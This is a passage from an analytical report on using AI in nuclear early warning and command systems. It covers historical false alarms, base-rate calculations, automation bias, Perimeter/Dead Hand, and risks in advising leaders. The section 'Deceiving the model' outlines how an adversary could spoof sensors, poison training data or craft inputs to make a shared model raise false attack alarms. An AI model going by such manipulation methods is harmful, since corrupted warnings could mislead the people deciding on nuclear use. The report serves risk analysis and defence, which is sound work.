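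It doesn't cover early warning. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese experts are interested in merging sensor data and optimistic that AI can recognise false alarms, so early warning is a plausible place for China to use AI first. That is an inference from what specialists write, and they may be describing research that the armed forces never adopt. There is even less evidence about Russia. Perimeter shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate part of the retaliation process, but it dates from long before modern machine learning and reveals little about what Russia's warning centres run today.

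The British government has promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That phrase suggests that Britain has not ruled out such use, but it doesn't confirm that there is any. France has endorsed a promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" could cover warning and advice, but the promise would still allow AI to assist the humans involved.

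According to Lin, no country's specific uses are public, and that includes India and Pakistan. The balance of benefits and drawbacks might be different for them than for the United States. Both have less command infrastructure, so crews may have less sensor data to get through. But missiles fired between neighbours arrive within minutes, which would make any promise of faster assessment attractive and leave even less time to check it. Discussion of AI and these two countries has mainly been about outsiders using software to monitor them. Rhombus officials say their system once helped to calm tension between the two by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The company is selling the product and nobody has independently confirmed the story, but if true, it is one of the better examples of what AI could do.

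### Why adopt it soon?

One argument for acting soon is that the United States is replacing its NC3 equipment and may keep the new equipment for decades. Neuman says AI has to be part of this next generation. Adding new software to old military systems is slow and expensive, as Cotton's complaints show, so if AI is going to be useful, it is better to design for it now than to add it to a finished system in the 2040s. Neuman also says the United States will "lose" if it does not consider AI, but that depends on what rivals do and on whether their adoption of AI puts the United States at a disadvantage.

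Modernisation is a stronger reason to design systems with AI in mind now than to rely on AI soon. Engineers could put data into common formats, leave connections for later software and make sure that everything works with the AI switched off. They can do this without choosing a model today, which would be obsolete long before the equipment.

Lin also argues for starting with easy, low-stakes uses such as maintenance, because they let a military learn how AI fails while failures do little harm. A military that refuses all AI until a crisis or a rival forces it to adopt some would have to learn this under much worse conditions.

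Supporters can also fairly argue that AI should be compared with the existing mix of tired crews and older software, which has produced false alarms. AI would reduce risk if it made serious mistakes less often than that mix does, even if it was far from perfect. However, few of the numbers needed to make this comparison are public.

### More data than anyone can read

Cotton said that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor". Agahi makes the same argument about early warning, where analysts may not get through satellite, radar and intelligence data quickly enough in a crisis. She reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has announced plans for software that would combine these sources and find connections analysts might miss.

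There is decent evidence that unread data is a problem, because the people who run the system keep complaining about it. There is less evidence that AI solves it, since announced plans don't show that the software works. The software can reduce nuclear risk only if the unread data contains something that would improve a decision. That seems likely in the weeks before a war, when photographs of bases and reports of troop movements pile up, but less likely in the first few minutes of an apparent attack, when officers lack certainty more than data.

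This is why Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested that the best case for AI may be preventing trouble in peacetime or during a period of heightened warning. By the time a president has five minutes to choose a war plan, he said, the situation is already terrible no matter who is deciding. The Rhombus story about Pakistan would be such a success, because it involves showing that a worrying movement is harmless before anyone reacts.

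A system of that sort has to be right about rare events. The New Republic reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The average is weak evidence of how useful the software would be for nuclear warning, because it could do well on thousands of routine predictions and still fail on the one that matters. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, says that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US government did. If so, that is more relevant than the average, but it is a single case chosen by an adviser to the company.

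### Fewer false alarms

Agahi describes several ways AI could make warning more accurate. One is the Northrop Grumman software for reducing false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat pattern a satellite sees from a suspected launch, called its infrared signature, with those of earlier launches. It could also look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest the sensor is broken.

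Of these, finding broken sensors is the most promising use. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Technicians can take a suspect sensor out of service and examine it, so developers can learn whether the software was right. The software also doesn't have to judge what an enemy intends.

Matching signatures is more difficult. It would help only if the stored examples covered the object being tracked, and a new type of missile might match none of them. Even a correct match can mislead. A system could correctly identify a rocket carrying a weather satellite as a rocket, but deciding that it isn't an attack requires knowing who launched it, where it is going and what is happening in the world. Agahi herself distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat.

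If software filters out most false tracks, whether that lowers the risk of war also depends on how officers treat the ones that get through. As an invented example, if a warning centre saw 100 false tracks a year and officers wrongly believed one in every thousand, they would be fooled about once a decade. If software removed 90 of the 100 and officers remained equally sceptical about the other ten, they would be fooled about once a century.

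But officers may not remain equally sceptical. A track that has passed an expensive AI filter looks more credible, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). If officers came to believe one in a hundred of the remaining false tracks, they would again be fooled once a decade, and the filter would have no benefit. Because the filter in this example cuts false tracks tenfold, it helps if trust in the remaining ones rises less than tenfold and makes things worse if trust rises more. Keeping the rise below tenfold may well be achievable, but showing this requires measuring how often officers believe the remaining false tracks, as well as how many the software removes.

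The filter must also avoid discarding real missiles. A country that depends on launching quickly will want a filter that lets doubtful tracks through, so it will get more false alarms. A country willing to absorb an attack before responding can use a stricter filter.

### More minutes for the president

According to Keating, advocates say AI could identify threats faster than people can and offer the president a list of responses. More time for such a serious decision would clearly be good, but AI would add less than this suggests.

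In Bruce Blair's timetable, a satellite detects a launch after about a minute and the warning teams report at minute four. Software that classified the launch instantly and perfectly could save about three minutes. It would not shorten the next steps, which are getting the president and advisers onto a call (about five minutes) and briefing them (one minute). If the president still had to decide by minute 17, the time for deliberation would grow from seven minutes to ten. But radars would still not pick up the missiles until between minutes 10 and 15, because software cannot bring them into view sooner, so all three extra minutes would come before a second type of sensor had confirmed the attack.

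Cotton's example of cutting work from hours to minutes makes more sense in a slower crisis than in a surprise attack, when nobody has a couple of hours and the president would choose from plans prepared in advance. The slower crisis might be a regional war in which an enemy has used one nuclear weapon and the president wants a response that no existing plan contains. Faster staff work would then leave more time to think, talk to allies and call the adversary.

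This would reduce risk only if leaders spent the saved time on those things. In a crisis without a fixed deadline, faster options might lead to a faster decision. Cotton also doesn't mention that during the two hours staff officers spend working on a plan, they notice errors, argue and sometimes discover that the request was a bad idea. A plan that arrives in two minutes hasn't had that scrutiny. Keating adds that a model would have almost no real experience of nuclear war to learn from, so its suggestions would have to draw on exercises, theory and books. These objections apply much less to Cotton's more modest request for an up-to-date picture of his own forces, which staff can check against reports from the units.

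### Intruders, worn parts and people with access

The remaining benefits get less attention, but most are easier to defend. One is detecting intrusions into NC3, which Scharre and Depp say is already being worked on. Such software typically learns a network's normal traffic and flags departures from it. Companies already use similar tools, and NC3's hundreds of linked components give an attacker many places to hide.

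The software would have to catch attacks that existing defences miss without giving attackers a new way in. A program that monitors the whole network needs access to all of it, so an attacker who took it over could use it to hide the intrusion. The software should also alert a person without interfering with communication links. If it cut a link because of a false alarm during a crisis, it might block a legitimate order or warning, and the loss of communications could look like the start of an attack.

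Lin cites a 2023 report that the Air Force had adopted an AI-enabled program as its official system for predictive maintenance. Rose suggested applying the method to NC3 equipment. This could improve nuclear safety, because a part replaced before it fails can't cause a false alarm or cut off a command post. The main requirement is enough records of past failures to train a model. Those exist for aircraft engines, but some NC3 equipment is old and rare, and a model can't learn much from a component that has failed only twice. Commanders would also have to continue routine inspections even with the software in place.

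Lin's favourite example of AI strengthening human control is deciding who gets access to the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program decides who may work with them, and it can disqualify people for reasons including drug misuse, financial trouble, criminal conduct, emotional disorders and security violations. The program requires continuous evaluation, and AI could go through new information as it arrives and flag cases for a human to review. Lin cites reports of AI helping to evaluate more than a million holders of US security clearances, which suggests that the method works on a large scale, but not that it flags the right people. He also proposes using AI to confirm people's identity at the door from patterns of behaviour, such as the way they walk.

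To reduce risk, automated vetting would have to find dangerous people whom supervisors overlook, without producing so many false flags that reviewers stop paying attention. It would also have to avoid frightening staff into hiding their problems. A missile officer who expects software to flag a visit to a psychiatrist may decide not to go, which would leave reviewers with less information about that officer. Recognising someone's walk is a simpler task, but sites would still need a way to admit an officer whose walk has changed because of a sprained ankle.

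### Putting four uses through Lin's test

Maintenance does well on Lin's six criteria for a lower-risk use, while generating options for a president does badly. The four uses in the table are less clear-cut. Lin does not assess them one by one, so the entries are this report's judgements based on his criteria.

| Criterion | Flagging staff for review | Detecting intruders | Routing launch orders | Screening missile tracks |
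|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Mostly, though a false flag can harm a career | Yes, if it only raises alarms | No | No |
| Industry does something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ordinary network traffic | Only in part |
| Time for human review | Days or weeks | Usually, though less during an attack | Seconds | About three minutes |
| A clear truth to check against | Weak, since it involves judging character | Good for known attacks, poor for new ones | Good for delivery, poor for secrecy | Good for test launches, none for a real attack |
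| The rest works without it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the old routes remain | Yes, if crews still see the raw data |
| An independent safeguard | Supervisors and physical security | Other defences and backup links | Crews check the codes, and other routes carry copies | Radar, provided leaders wait for it |

Flagging staff and detecting intruders both pass if the software only alerts people. Message routing fails if the AI picks a single path. It comes close to passing if the AI adds a path while the older channels carry the same message, because a bad choice then does no harm. This gives up some of the secrecy Neuman hoped for, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept less certain delivery in exchange for more secrecy.

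Using AI to screen missile tracks does not yet meet Lin's criteria. Mistakes could be catastrophic, there is very little time for review, and the independent safeguard works only if leaders wait for the radars. But this use might also prevent the most harm, since a false alarm is one of the most direct routes to an accidental nuclear war. Lin's criteria measure an application's danger, not its value, so a government that adopted only the uses that meet them would be prudent but might leave the biggest problem unaddressed.

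A cautious government could run the screening software alongside the existing system for several years without showing its results to the officers on duty. Analysts would compare the two after every missile test, space launch and false alarm. This would cost little and could not mislead anyone in a crisis. The most informative cases would be the events that the crews or the older software got wrong. If the AI identified those correctly without making new errors, the argument for showing its output to officers would be much stronger.

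## What can go wrong when AI interprets warnings or advises leaders?

AI in a warning centre could mistake false data for an attack, and the people relying on it might not notice in time. Crews caught several false alarms during the Cold War because they could compare the alarm with other evidence, or knew something the computer did not take into account. AI could preserve or remove those checks, depending largely on where its data comes from. Advice to leaders is harder to check than a warning, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to compare it with.

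### Moonrise over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD. The report gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar's signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over the part of the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared.

Accounts differ on whether the people in charge calmly checked the system or came close to panic. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando writes in the journal *Survival* that the radar station identified the Moon before NORAD had informed the president. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

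The 99.9 per cent figure measured how closely the echoes matched what the designers expected an attack to look like. The designers hadn't thought of the Moon, so the figure didn't account for the chance that the Moon had caused the echoes. Many machine-learning classifiers have the same weakness. Their confidence scores divide 100 per cent among categories their developers chose, such as "missile", "aircraft" and "sensor fault", so something outside the list may still get a high score in whichever category it most resembles.

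### A simulated attack, 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

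*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a simulation that appeared on displays at four command posts at once and had all the marks of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him of one phone call reporting about 250 missiles and a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski said he was a minute away from calling President Carter when a third call informed him that other warning systems showed no launches.

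*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to be read by President Carter. NORAD's screens had shown more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but Brown wrote that the satellites were working normally and had detected nothing to match the display. The radars had detected nothing either. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions within a minute because they received critical sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

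Brown found the episode reassuring overall, though he was defending his own department's system. He told Carter that nobody had ordered US nuclear forces to a higher alert, but Wright describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Six minutes is also slow by Blair's timetable, which requires warning teams to state their confidence by minute four. The teams had already seen the contradictions and might well have reported low confidence by then, but the formal judgement would have come late.

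### Five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have started a war with a barrage of missiles. RFE/RL adds that he did not entirely trust the recently installed satellite system and that ground radars still had not confirmed the launches minutes later. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that Petrov also described "a funny feeling in my gut" to the reporter David Hoffman.

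A program could easily have taken into account that the radars had detected nothing. It could have allowed for the satellite system being new only if its developers had programmed it to give that system's warnings less weight. Petrov inferred that the alarm was false because it showed only five missiles. That was a good guess about American strategy, but an enemy might also fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts, so a rule that treated every small attack as false would be dangerous. We also can't estimate from one case how often officers' hunches are correct.

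Writers often say that Petrov saved the world, but his superiors might not have ordered a launch even if he had passed on the alert. They could have waited for the radars, and they too might have doubted an attack with only five missiles. Orlando, however, thinks they would almost certainly have ordered a launch. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov flagged the incident as a false alarm, while Orlando says that he took no action. NTI's version seems more plausible for an officer whose job was to report on warnings. In both accounts, he did not pass on the false report as a real attack.

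### Would AI have believed the 1979 data?

Lin argues that an AI asked to combine all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack in the 1979 incident for a real one. A realistic simulation is designed to contain the readings that sensors would produce in a real attack, so recognising it as false requires information from outside the sensor data.

Brown's memo supports only part of this argument. The simulated missiles appeared in NORAD's computers, while the satellites and radars detected nothing. An AI at the Pentagon with a direct satellite feed would have received one data stream showing missiles and another showing none, and even a simple program could have flagged the discrepancy. Lin would be right about an AI that received only NORAD's processed output, because it would have had no data to contradict that output.

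The wiring at the time made both outcomes possible. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that all four main command posts received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar system that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other sensors, including the radars that would first detect Soviet land-based missiles, sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. In a land-based missile attack, the other three command posts would therefore have had their own satellite data but relied on NORAD for radar confirmation.

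Lin's argument applies fully to a simulation that enters at the sensors and affects all of them consistently. People would then need other information, such as a phone call to a radar site or the knowledge that a test was under way. Software could also use a test schedule if someone connected it. The remedies in 1979 were simpler. Brown reported a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Both measures would help an AI system as much as a human crew.

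Lin writes that people can sometimes guess at what nobody has yet discovered, whereas AI "relies entirely on data and explicit frameworks". This is too strong if it means that a model must fail on anything missing from its training data. Machine learning, by Lin's own description, generalises to similar data, and a model trained on many launches may well recognise one it has never processed. It is hard to know, though, when a new case is similar enough. The human crews in 1979 hadn't seen a real nuclear attack either, and Brown admits that they could not immediately identify the display as false. They did better than NORAD's computers because they could consult other sources.

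Orlando goes further than Lin, claiming that the slightest departure from standard procedure can paralyse or fool an AI system. His evidence is the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. Neither is strong evidence about a warning system built today. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and CAPTCHAs are meant to defeat software, whereas engineers would design a warning system's inputs to be easy for it to process. An adversary, however, might try to create inputs that defeat the system, as CAPTCHAs do.

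### Flagging unfamiliar data

Developers can also build software that flags unfamiliar inputs, as in Agahi's proposal to look for odd patterns in sensor readings. A typical version compares new readings with those from training and calculates how much they differ. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the software passes the case to a person instead of giving a verdict.

This would probably have worked in June 1980, when a failing chip at NORAD began inserting 2s in place of the zeros that normally gave the number of attacking missiles. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, then more, then none, then land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that officers disbelieved the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts were receiving different figures. Software could have caught all three problems.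 It would have caught the 1960 error, when the Moon was mistaken for missiles, only if it measured something that distinguishes the Moon from a group of missiles.

The 1979 simulation is much harder to catch this way. There is no data from a real mass attack, so developers would have to train the model on simulated attacks. A good simulation that leaked into the live system would then look familiar, and the software would let it through. If the developers left simulations out of training, the software would flag the 1979 data, but it would also flag a real attack, because nothing in the training data would resemble one. Changing the limit doesn't solve this, because a false event and a real but unprecedented one can both score high for unfamiliarity.

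Checking where data came from avoids the problem and does not require machine learning. A message could carry a code showing which sensor produced it and whether it is part of a test, and a program could compare what NORAD sent with what NORAD received. NORAD adopted a comparison of this kind after June 1980, along with a display of its own outgoing messages, which its staff previously could not see.

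Some unexpected events will still cause errors. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine fired a missile in training, and its path seemed to lead towards the United States. GAO said in 1981 that similar errors could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985, it told Congress that false events were still occurring.

### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The inputs in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the true yearly chance of an attack.

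Suppose a sensor channel, meaning a sensor and the software that interprets its data, checks for an attack every minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million. A year contains 525,600 minutes, so the channel produces about 0.53 false alarms a year, or one every 1.9 years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000 and the channel detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks, it also produces about 0.0001 true alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, or about one in 5,300. A president who launched because of an alarm from this channel alone would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

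The system could add a second channel with the same accuracy and raise an alarm only when both report an attack in the same minute. If their errors are independent, the chance of a double false alarm in any minute is one in a million times one in a million, or about one every 1.9 million years. The system would miss slightly more real attacks, since both channels must detect them, but an alarm would be about 99.5 per cent likely to be real.

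Finally, suppose one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and 1 per cent of its false detections in one channel come with a matching false detection in the other. Double false alarms now happen about once in 190 years, and the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 1.9 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.9 years | 0.02% (about 1 in 5,300) |
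| Two independent channels that must agree | 1.9 million years | 99.5% |
| Two channels through one model, with 1% of errors matched | 190 years | 1.9% |

A better model would not make up for the loss of independence in this example. If the shared model produced one-tenth as many false alarms in each channel, but 1 per cent of them still appeared in both, a double alarm would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being real. That is a far lower chance than with two cruder channels whose errors were independent. At the original error rate, a double alarm would be more likely real than false only if fewer than about one in 5,300 false alarms appeared in both channels. Developers would find it hard to show this by testing, because they would need to observe thousands of false alarms and repeat the test whenever they changed the model.

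The example makes simplifications that affect its results. Radars detect a missile minutes after a satellite does, so a real system has to allow more than one minute for the second confirmation. If it allowed ten, the chance that an alarm from independent channels was real would fall from 99.5 to about 95 per cent. Real sensors also share power supplies, communication links and computers, so their errors are never fully independent. The results also depend heavily on the assumed chance of attack. If it were 1 in 100, as it might be in a year of severe crisis, an alarm from the shared model would have about a 65 per cent chance of being real. Anyone interpreting an alarm therefore needs some estimate, from a source other than the sensor data, of how likely an attack was beforehand.

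Real warning systems have raised initial alarms far more often than this imaginary one. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Four cases between October 1979 and June 1980 went to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, which includes the president. People kept many false alarms from reaching the White House by comparing evidence at each stage, and a shared model might undermine that comparison.

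### May AI count as one of the two confirmations?

The two-sensor rule, which requires a second sensor to confirm an alarm, protects best when the two reports also travel separately to the people who compare them. An AI assessment of satellite data adds no new measurement, so it should not count as the second confirmation of a satellite alarm. If the satellite registers sunlight as a rocket plume, the AI starts with the same false reading.

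The case is less clear when AI interprets the radar data and separate software interprets the satellite data. This can still provide two confirmations, because the measurements differ and no single program handles both. Using AI for both sensors might also be acceptable if the two models had different developers and training data. But if both models had learned what an attack looks like from the same simulations, they could make the same mistake.

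The 1979 incident shows how easily people could mistake repeated data for independent reports. The attack appeared at four command posts, so, as Wright notes, it didn't look like a local fault. But all four displays were repeating data from NORAD's computer, so they amounted to one report. AI could make such repetition harder to notice. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence messages that mention a satellite alert, and an officer might take the summary as independent support for that alert.

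Merging satellite and radar data does let a program check that a missile's position makes sense in both, which might catch an error that separate programs would miss. Engineers could keep this benefit by running the merged analysis alongside the separate channels and giving officers all three results. The merged result could then give a reason for doubt, but it should not replace confirmation from either channel.

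### Predicting Putin or Xi

Jon Wolfsthal, who works on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault he had heard from several people who wanted to give the president an interactive computer program to predict what Putin or Xi would do, based on everything the leader had said or written. Wolfsthal asked how anyone could know that Putin believes what he has said or written. The program might reflect Putin's words very accurately, but its predictions could still rest on the assumption that he meant them, which nobody can test.

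Leaders make nuclear threats to frighten opponents, reassure allies or impress people at home. A model trained on Putin's threats may learn to predict his next speech without learning to predict whether he would carry out a threat. The most useful evidence, such as what he tells his generals in private, is mostly missing from the training data.

Suppose an AI program estimates an 80 per cent chance that Xi Jinping would back down after an American strike on a naval base. To test whether such estimates are reliable, analysts would need many similar crises in which the program had given the same estimate, so they could check whether the leader backed down in about eight out of ten, but there are no such crises. A good record of predicting China's behaviour in trade disputes would be little help, because the stakes and the people making the decisions would be different.

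Human analysts have the same shortage of cases, and presidents still listen to them. Software could also find every statement Xi has made about a particular island, and staff could check the quotations. But when human analysts disagree, their disagreement shows the president that the evidence is weak, whereas a single percentage may hide this. Asking several models would not necessarily help, because if they were all trained on the same speeches, their agreement could be as misleading as agreement between two sensor channels that share one model.

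### Advice without reasons

People generally cannot trace how an advanced model reached a result. So an adviser might be able to tell the president that troop movements resemble past preparations for war, but not whether the model was responding to the movements or to something irrelevant that happened to accompany them.

Reasons were valuable in June 1980 because others could check them. An officer who said that the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers made no sense gave colleagues two claims they could confirm within seconds. A confidence score of 87 per cent contains no such claims to check. Language models can give reasons for their conclusions, but staff would still have to check the facts independently and could not assume that those reasons had produced the answer.

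People are partly opaque too. Petrov's gut feeling was no easier to inspect than a neural network, and people sometimes invent explanations after the event. Still, his commanders could have asked him what he had noticed and judged his answer against what they knew of him. It is reasonable to accept opaque software when a long record shows that it works, as with a program that predicts engine failures. No such record exists for advice about nuclear war, so opaque software cannot be accepted on that basis.

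### Why people might believe it anyway

Automation bias could lead people to base a decision on a software error. Lin describes an extreme case, raised by specialists in Rome, in which AI handles everything from the sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation and the national leader has no other information. He also says that people often defer too much to computers, citing a consultancy and a business magazine. This is plausible, but it is little evidence of how often a trained warning crew would accept a wrong answer. A good test would show crews simulated attacks and false alarms, give only some crews an AI verdict, and count how often each group believed a false alarm.

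Cold War false alarms give mixed evidence on whether people defer to computers. Crews in 1979 and 1980 dealt with false indications all the time and quickly doubted their screens. Petrov doubted his partly because the system was new. But in June 1980 Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines even though NORAD reported by phone that it had no sign of a launch. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards the command told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Deference to a computer may therefore come from written procedures as well as from psychology, and procedures are easier to change.

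Better software might make this problem worse. Crews who see false alarms every week practise questioning them. If AI removed nearly all false alarms, a young officer might serve for years without seeing the system make a serious mistake, and then have a few minutes to recognise one. Exercises with deliberate software errors could replace some of that practice. Frequent false alarms are also risky, because crews may stop taking them seriously. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 incident about "complacency" in handling them.

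Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, adds to the danger. Wright attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 alarm to low tension between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month. According to a National Security Archive summary, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the same alarm at a tense moment. Petrov is a counterexample because he doubted an alarm when tension was very high, but he is only one officer.

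A leader who expects an attack may accept a program's warning at once but demand more evidence for an all-clear. Staff can unintentionally reinforce this bias by asking a language model for signs that Russia is preparing to strike. It will probably find some, because large forces are always moving somewhere. Staff could also routinely ask for the strongest innocent explanation and give the president both answers. This is one of the more promising uses of such a model, though it would still need facts that people can verify.

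### Deceiving the model

An adversary could deceive a model by changing what its sensors detect, tampering with its training data or breaking into the network between the sensors and the software. A country preparing a first strike would most likely want the software to miss its missiles, for example by making their launch resemble a routine space launch. It would have little reason to cause a false alarm that might trigger retaliation against itself. A terrorist group or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight might have reason to cause one.

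The 1 per cent rate of matched errors in the calculation above covers only accidental errors. Deception could make matched errors more common, because someone who understood a model shared by both channels could search for inputs that made it falsely report an attack in both. If every error were matched, the second channel would add no protection, and the chance that an alarm was real would fall back to about one in 5,300. If the channels did not share a model, the attacker would have to deceive two different systems at the same time.

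A leader-prediction program would be easier to mislead, because the person it studies supplies much of the data. If Putin suspected that Washington used one, he could give a series of threatening speeches to appear more willing to fight than he was, or sound calm before an attack. Such tricks fool human analysts too, but analysts may ask why a leader has suddenly changed his tone. A program that treats all his statements as evidence of his beliefs would have to be designed to check for deception.

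### Who answers for a wrong assessment?

AI can contribute to a disaster even when it works as designed, because an old or mistaken record in its input can make its output wrong. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. She presents it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. When such an error leads to a strike, responsibility might lie with the people who kept the record, the developers, the officer who approved the strike or the commander who left too little time for checking, and each could plausibly blame another.

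Officials could blame a false alarm on an AI model's error and avoid examining the system around it. They were already doing this with simpler technology in 1980. Sagan criticises them for blaming false alarms on a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, when the design of the command system was also at fault. GAO's auditors attributed the false alerts to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. They also found that NORAD's computer programme had involved eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD.

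If an AI system kept an exact copy of its model and inputs, investigators could run it again after a failure and usually reproduce the mistake, which NORAD never managed to do with its 1979 failure. It would be harder to explain the mistake or show that a correction had removed similar ones. A government could make it harder for officials to avoid responsibility by naming, before a system enters service, the officer who approves it, the evidence that officer must see and the person with authority to switch it off.

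## Would a state let a machine order retaliation?

The Soviet Union came close to letting a machine order retaliation. In the 1980s it put into service Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which could send out an order for nuclear retaliation after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Russia still has it. According to published accounts, at least one person remains in the process, but the accounts differ on how much that person decides. Two American analysts have proposed a more automatic system for the United States, which already has other ways to make sure it can retaliate. Automation might also appeal to a leader who wants to threaten other countries, because a leader who has handed over the decision can no longer back down.

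### How Perimeter works

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public account based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. US officials confirmed key details. In Blair's description, retaliation would go through these steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the station on and lets it act alone later.
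2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment assembles a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. The nuclear missiles below launch without any action by their own crews.

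The Soviets tested this on 13 November 1984. A rocket relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors among Perimeter's triggers. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground, says the system would shut itself off if the line to the general staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, on the assumption that someone was alive to decide whether to retaliate. The shutdown detail is plausible, but the source is weak.

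These conditions require much more than a missile warning. None of the famous Cold War false alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions even if the system had been switched on. The greater danger is a limited war in which one real explosion coincides with a communications failure, and the system treats the two together as the destruction of the government.

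### The people in the bunker

Blair writes that a small team must carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 investigation in Wired, describes one man in a hidden bunker who receives the authority to retaliate and has a launch button. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* mentions three duty officers.

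The number of people involved matters less than whether they may refuse. An officer with real authority could wait or decide that something was wrong, but a crew that turns keys simply because of instrument readings adds little protection. Public sources don't establish which description is right.

Even an officer with the authority to decide might defer to the machine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they wrongly told the researchers that there had been other evidence. Someone alone in a bunker, with instruments showing explosions and no contact with Moscow, would have even less to check the machine against.

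The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so its purpose was more likely to reassure Soviet leaders than to frighten Washington. If they expected retaliation even after their deaths, they had less reason to fire at the first alarm. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, supports this reading, writing that since the early 1970s the main Soviet plan was to absorb an attack and then retaliate, using backup communications and reserve command posts. The reassurance had limits, though. Blair (2014) says that the Soviets also copied the American policy of launching on warning.

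### Has Russia brought it back?

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had expanded a command bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Many outlets treated this as the return of Dead Hand. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes the story and Podvig's objection that Russia could not have reactivated the system because it never switched it off. Podvig accepts that the bunker has had a significant upgrade, but sees no sign of a change in how Russian command works.

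According to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, reporters analysed more than two million documents and found thousands of orders for the site between 2018 and 2024, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and over 600 kilometres of electrical cable. Experts and senior Russian military sources told them the work was meant to install a modern, highly automated version of Perimeter.

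The purchases of steel and cable are good evidence of a bigger and stronger bunker, but they can't show what the equipment inside will do without a human order. Claims about that depend on the sources' word. Podvig's interpretation is more cautious and fits the documents just as well.

### The proposal for an American version

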